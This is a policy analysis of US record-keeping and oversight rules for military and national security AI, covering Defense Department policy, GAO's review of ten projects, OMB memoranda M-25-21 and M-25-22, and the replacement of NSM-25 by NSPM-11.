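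Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On this view, if an adversary fields better systems first, American troops may die while officials finish their reviews. Critics answer that haste can also cause casualties. NPR notes that AI researchers and international organisations have long warned that unpredictable weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and escalate wars quickly. GAO adds that responsible development helps troops to adopt AI "quickly and confidently". The department made that argument itself in 2022, presenting responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy.

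Hegseth does not estimate either risk, and his argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. Testing a target detector at dusk and in snow can delay it by months. An operation log requires money and storage, but once engineers have built it, the software writes it without delaying anyone. Hegseth also wants operators' feedback within days, and engineers would need logs to act on it. So even someone who accepts his view of the race has reason to keep most of the records the Commission wanted.

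### Which duties can officials waive?

The department set most of the duties described so far under its own authority. The official who makes a rule, or that official's superiors, can usually change it or grant exceptions. But the department can depart from a statute passed by Congress only where the statute allows it.

Suppose department policy required every project to describe its test data before fielding a system. A manager short of time could ask the Barrier Removal Board to waive the requirement. If a statute imposed the same requirement, the board could not waive it, and neither could the Secretary unless Congress had provided for it. The department could still ignore the statute. Congress would then have to respond through hearings, funding or new legislation, which it might not do if it never learned of the breach.

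Congress has so far mainly required the Defense Department to report on autonomous weapons, through the annual National Defense Authorization Acts that set policy for the department. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09. The 2025 act requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice to Congress of waivers under the directive. These provisions do not specify what a project must log.

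The 2026 act also requires the department to form a team for assessing AI models. A common assessment framework is due by June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. These requirements could become the strongest basis for documentation, since assessors can do little without a record of a model's origins and tests. However, officials will write the framework and could later weaken its details.

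Congress was considering further rules in 2026. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to that year's defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval did not make them law. A duty to keep a human in charge would be hard to enforce without logs showing what that person saw and decided.

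### Code written by AI

The department introduced a firm record-keeping requirement in an instruction on software that took effect on 8 September 2026, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets with which they generated or tested software. The record becomes part of a package of evidence about the software, comparable to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If a model is found to insert a particular security flaw, the department could use these records to find other programs the model helped to write.

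This provenance requirement is narrower than an audit trail, because a list of models and versions does not show which lines of code the AI wrote, what the programmer asked for, or who accepted the result. The instruction also requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Components must check performance benchmarks before deploying an AI capability and monitor them continuously afterwards.

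Developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for code that AI generates or modifies. They cannot blame the tool, but this rule could create a version of Elish's moral crumple zone. A programmer ordered to deliver faster may approve more AI-written code than anyone could read carefully, and would still be accountable for its flaws. The instruction binds the components more clearly than the 2021 memo does, but it is still department policy, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive any part not required by statute.

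### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's October 2026 report is the best available evidence of what project teams do. In its report on the fiscal 2025 defence authorization bill, a Senate committee had asked for a review of the department's responsible AI guidance. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies, two of which do intelligence work. The projects included automatic target recognition, AI agents, and tools for surveillance and tactical decisions.

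Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. GAO cautioned that the results cannot show how common any problem is. The components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Their answers describe practice before Hegseth's strategy. They also come from the offices responsible for the projects, which had some reason to present their work favourably.

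| Subject | What the ten components reported |
|---|---|
| Governance | All had taken at least one step to apply this tenet |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Project requirements | Four said that none matched the responsible AI tenets |
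| Monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it to be continuous; three did not know |

The answers on requirements matter most for record-keeping. Requirements are the buyer's formal statement of what a system must do, so if they leave out logging, the contractor has no obligation to build it and the testers have no reason to check for it. Adding logs later means reopening the design and probably the contract. The three uncertain answers on monitoring are harder to interpret, because Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. If nobody monitors those systems, a fall in accuracy like the vehicle detector's on new terrain could go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

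Two responses bear directly on documentation. The Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which are among the first things the Commission wanted agencies to record. The Marine Corps reported that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so its teams would have to work without them on the systems that outsiders are least able to check. The responses don't show how widespread these problems are, but both problems result from how the department buys and protects its AI, so other components probably have them too.

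The components also had difficulty learning from one another. The Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials attributed to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own governance system. In April 2026, CDAO's records showed 29 of the Pathway's 64 tasks unfinished, almost four years after the department adopted the plan. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the department and three other agencies were also not prepared to share lessons from buying AI, because their policies did not require staff to collect them.

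In October, GAO recommended that the department give the Working Council a charter that sets out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage in CDAO's Responsible AI Division. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing. These steps would help teams that want to follow the tenets, but they would not make the tenets binding or require any project to keep a log.

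In an email, the department agreed with both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October. The department did not answer NPR's question about when it would. CDAO officials had already told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during the restructuring.

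## Do White House and OMB rules require these records for national security AI?

The Defense Department wrote most of the rules described so far for itself, but it and other agencies are also subject to White House rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issues memoranda covering ordinary government systems. Presidents issue separate directives for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. The OMB memoranda require many of the records the Commission wanted. A 2024 framework required similar records for high-impact AI in national security systems, but President Trump rescinded it in June 2026 and ordered a replacement.

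### The rules for ordinary systems

In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. One of its principles is that the design and use of AI, along with relevant inputs and outputs, should be "well documented and traceable, as appropriate and to the extent practicable". Agencies must also list their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year, publish the list where practicable, and fix or retire any use that conflicts with the order. The order shares some ideas with the Commission's Key Considerations, issued five months earlier, but this is weak evidence of influence because the order doesn't cite the Commission. It cites the Defense Department's principles, which already included "traceable".

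The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Historical and Revision Notes*, is better evidence. It required OMB's director to consider the April 2021 Key Considerations, which it cites by name, when writing AI guidance for agencies. OMB did not have to adopt them, and its later guidance excludes national security systems, the Commission's main concern. The act also made the inventories a legal requirement until about early 2028, so OMB cannot simply cancel them before then, but it exempted the Defense Department.

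In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The new memorandum merges the earlier rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses what stayed the same, and that emphasis is fair for most of the records.

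Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test it and complete a written impact assessment. The assessment states the system's purpose and expected benefit, summarises the data used to build and test it, and sets out its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must examine the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

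The signature is the civilian rules' closest equivalent to the Commission's named accountable person. But OMB wants agencies to let officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level". The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) presents the policy as a way to avoid new layers of approval. After a failure, an investigator would find a name on the form, but it might belong to a manager with little say over the budget or the choice of supplier.

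Each agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, and the officer must review the waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them.

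M-25-21 dropped some of the earlier duties. Agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or offer a way to opt out where practicable. They also no longer have to publish totals for uses that they don't have to list individually, including the Defense Department's ordinary uses. Under M-24-10, those totals would have shown how many of these uses affected rights or safety and whether they followed the minimum practices.

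M-25-21 is weakest on logs. It requires "proper system and use documentation" during monitoring, but requires processes for traceability only "where possible". Elsewhere it describes traceability as the ability to track and internally audit datasets. The Commission's description also covered what the system did in use and what its operators did. An agency could probably satisfy the memorandum without logging how long an operator looked at an alert before acting on it.

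OMB's companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts renewed since then. Agencies should obtain enough information from vendors to complete the impact assessment. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, using test data that the vendor should not be able to see. They must also describe the vendor's own testing, and cannot stop the agency from sharing the results internally. OMB suggests that agencies consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new features. These terms give the agency independent evidence of how well a model works, but do not force the vendor to reveal how it trained the model. They would help with the Air Force's complaint about opaque proprietary models, provided the models were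 in ordinary systems.

### What the rules leave out

By statute, a system is a national security system if its use involves intelligence, codes that protect national security information, the command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. A system also qualifies if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission, although routine business systems such as payroll and logistics do not qualify on that ground, or if an agency must protect it at all times as classified. The Defense Department therefore runs both national security systems and ordinary ones, and the civilian rules treat it differently from the agencies of the Intelligence Community.

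| Rule | National security systems | Intelligence agencies | Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 | Excludes "AI used in defense or national security systems" | Excludes bodies with "functions that lie wholly within the Intelligence Community" | Excludes the whole department |
| M-25-21 | Excludes AI "when it is being used as a component of a National Security System" | Exempt from the inventory; the high-impact rules "do not apply to elements of the Intelligence Community" | Exempt from the inventory, but not from the high-impact rules |
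| M-25-22 | Excludes "AI acquired for use as a component of a National Security System" | Its requirements "do not apply to elements of the Intelligence Community" | Covered for ordinary systems |

M-24-10 had also excluded national security systems. Responding to public comments, OMB (2024) agreed that such systems needed rules but said it had no authority to include them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had reserved them for a separate memorandum. Secrecy may be a reason to withhold records about these systems from the public, but it is not a reason for an agency to go without those records.

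In M-25-21, OMB notes that other policies govern national security systems and cites as examples the Defense Department's Responsible AI Pathway, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. OMB does not mention the framework that President Biden had issued for these systems six months earlier, although it was still in force.

### One classifier, three uses

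Suppose a company sells an image classifier that sometimes mistakes a tripod for a rifle. The Department of Homeland Security uses it in a warehouse to count surveying equipment, and at a border crossing to pick out vehicles whose scans seem to show weapons. The Army uses it to suggest targets from drone video. The table shows how the rules apply to each use in December 2026, assuming that both Homeland Security systems are unclassified and that the contracts are recent.

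| Use | Rules | Records the rules require | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting stock | M-25-21 and M-25-22, but probably not the high-impact practices | Inventory entry; contract terms on testing and monitoring | The inventory entry |
| Choosing vehicles to search | M-25-21, including the high-impact practices, and M-25-22 | The same, plus test results, a signed impact assessment, monitoring and any waiver | The inventory entry, without sensitive law enforcement details; summaries of waivers |
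| Suggesting targets | NSPM-11, Defense Department policy and the law of war | Whatever the department's policy and any policy issued under NSPM-11 require | Possibly nothing |

At the border, the classifier is presumed to be high-impact because M-25-21 lists weapon detection in law enforcement. An official could rebut the presumption by explaining in writing that officers do not rely mainly on the classifier's output, and the agency would have to publish a summary of that decision. If officers wrongly detained a surveyor, an investigator could read the impact assessment, see who signed it, and check whether anyone had tested the classifier on tripods.

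In the warehouse, the same mistake produces a wrong stock count, so light documentation seems proportionate. That would change if the warehouse held high-value property, which M-25-21 names among the assets that can make a use high-impact. If the Army ran the warehouse, the classifier would not appear in a public inventory, because the Defense Department is exempt. If either department moved the stock system to a classified network, it would probably become a national security system, and both OMB memoranda would no longer apply.

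Agencies generally decide for themselves whether a system meets the statutory definition, and they don't have to explain publicly why a system falls outside M-25-21. The memorandum does require them to publish a summary when they decide that a listed use is not high-impact.

If the AI analyzing drone video mistakes a surveyor's tripod for a weapon, the surveyor could be killed. The Commission's standard of justified confidence calls for the strongest evidence in this case, but neither OMB memorandum requires any. The 2024 framework required some until June 2026.

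### The 2024 framework

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules for AI used as a component of a national security system.

The framework banned agencies outright from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to take humans out of the critical steps in a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. It banned other uses unless agencies met certain conditions. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously, and only if trained staff oversaw the estimates.

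A second category, high-impact uses, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create or worsen significant risks, such as those to safety or civil liberties. It included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when that could affect their liberty. The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. A program that only suggested targets to an analyst might not count as part of a weapon, in which case the high-impact rules would probably have applied.

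For high-impact uses, agencies had to write a risk and impact assessment that stated the system's purpose, explained why AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and documented possible ways the system could fail. They also had to record, as far as practicable, where the data came from and whether it covered the situations the system would encounter. If an agency could not see a vendor's data, it had to obtain an adequate description. Where practicable, an independent reviewer who had not worked on the system was to evaluate it for its intended use.

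Agencies also had to send the President's national security adviser an annual inventory of their high-impact AI uses, including the risks of each and how they were managing them. Chief AI Officers could waive a required practice for up to a year at a time, but had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The public was supposed to get less information, mainly an annual count of waivers and as much of the oversight officials' reports as secrecy allowed.

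The White House told agencies to identify who assesses risks and to set up ways of holding developers, operators and users to account. Agencies also had to establish processes for reporting and investigating misuse, and update whistleblower protections. The framework suggested that oversight officials develop standard documentation and record incidents and lessons learned. Of the presidential and OMB rules, the framework came closest to the Commission's list for the systems the Commission cared about most, but it did not require time-ordered logs of what a system and its operators did. Departments had to cover "standards for AI evaluations and auditing" in their data policies, but could decide the content themselves.

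The framework also does not cite the Commission and offers no direct evidence of its influence. For further good practice, it refers readers to M-24-10, the Defense Department's Pathway and other documents. Some of the Commission's ideas may have reached the framework through M-24-10, since Congress had told OMB to consider them, but the text does not show whether they did.

Agencies had to start following the practices by late April 2025, so the rules applied for little more than a year. Because the inventories went to the White House rather than the public, outsiders cannot easily tell how many agencies complied.

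### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 and "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The "ideological mandates" may refer to the framework's instruction that Chief AI Officers promote equity and inclusion. But the rescission also removed the requirement to document how a system might fail, which does not seem ideological.

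The new policy has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Adoption means removing unnecessary barriers so that national security staff get the newest models without delay. Adaptation means favouring commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers. Assurance and accountability are more directly relevant to records.

Under the assurance pillar, AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must rigorously test, evaluate, validate and verify it. They must also ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that enforces that rule would learn of important changes to a model, which are among the things the Commission wanted it to document.

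The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. Monitoring can produce an audit trail only if someone saves the results. A classifier that an operator can watch on a live screen and switch off appears to meet the definition, even if it stores nothing and an investigator who arrives a week later has no record of what it did. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which includes analysing a malfunction, but the unclassified text never uses the term again. The unclassified text also doesn't mention documentation, logs or audit trails.

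The accountability pillar forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy law. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". Read literally, "these obligations" are only the ones just listed. A commander whose unit fires on a surveyor abroad is answerable under the law of war and ordinary military discipline, but the pillar does not clearly add to that accountability.

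NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. An agency head who makes an exception must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. This report is the one written record that NSPM-11 is specific about, and it would document dealings with a supplier rather than the behaviour of a system.

The memorandum leaves the general rules to a further policy. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for national security systems, was to issue it with OMB's director by about 3 September 2026. The policy must include "implementation and reporting requirements" and be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". If the drafters follow M-25-21 closely, these systems would again need impact assessments, monitoring and a signature from the official who accepts the risk. But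 M-25-21 exempts the intelligence agencies from those practices, and the qualifier "to the extent appropriate" would allow the drafters to omit almost any of them.

A limited search found no published version of this policy. It may be late, or it may exist but not be public. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due at the same time and could also contain record-keeping rules. Officials had until about 3 October to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy on AI risk for White House review, and both could lead to better test records. Agencies may still be following internal policies they wrote under NSM-25, because NSPM-11 directs them to revise their policies only after the new guidance appears.

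### Three readings of NSPM-11

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum removes safeguards without replacing them. EPIC is right that the framework's banned uses, high-impact list and minimum practices have no equivalent in the new text, but it does not mention the governance policy that NSPM-11 orders, which could restore many of them. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The wording is narrow, but it does not take those protections away, because the same sentence also requires agencies to respect the Constitution.

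Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, give separate and more favourable assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Defense Department, finds more continuity than change. He argues that both memoranda keep humans responsible for what AI does, but he has doubts about whether this White House will carry out its own policy. The two texts support him on human responsibility and testing, but not on records. The earlier framework specified assessments, inventories and waiver reports, while NSPM-11 only orders someone else to write rules, so continuity on records depends on what the new policy requires.

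Much of the disagreement about how far policy has moved comes from comparing NSPM-11 with different earlier policies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compares it with NSM-25 and sees a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compares it with Trump's own 2025 directives and finds it more restrained, partly because it demands rigorous testing. The 2024 framework also required testing, and its requirements for high-impact uses were more detailed.

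Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that NSPM-11 makes assurance "a term of the contract". The government depends on models it did not build, so it uses its buying power to obtain systems it can test, monitor and switch off. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also expects the four pillars to become contract requirements. The text of NSPM-11 only partly supports this. It mentions contract clauses when it forbids vendors to disable or alter systems, and it threatens to end the contracts of companies that defy the policy, but it does not say what access or test results a vendor must provide. M-25-22 does say this, but it excludes national security systems. A Homeland Security office buying the classifier for border searches therefore has clearer instructions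 on what to demand from the vendor than an Army office buying it to suggest targets.
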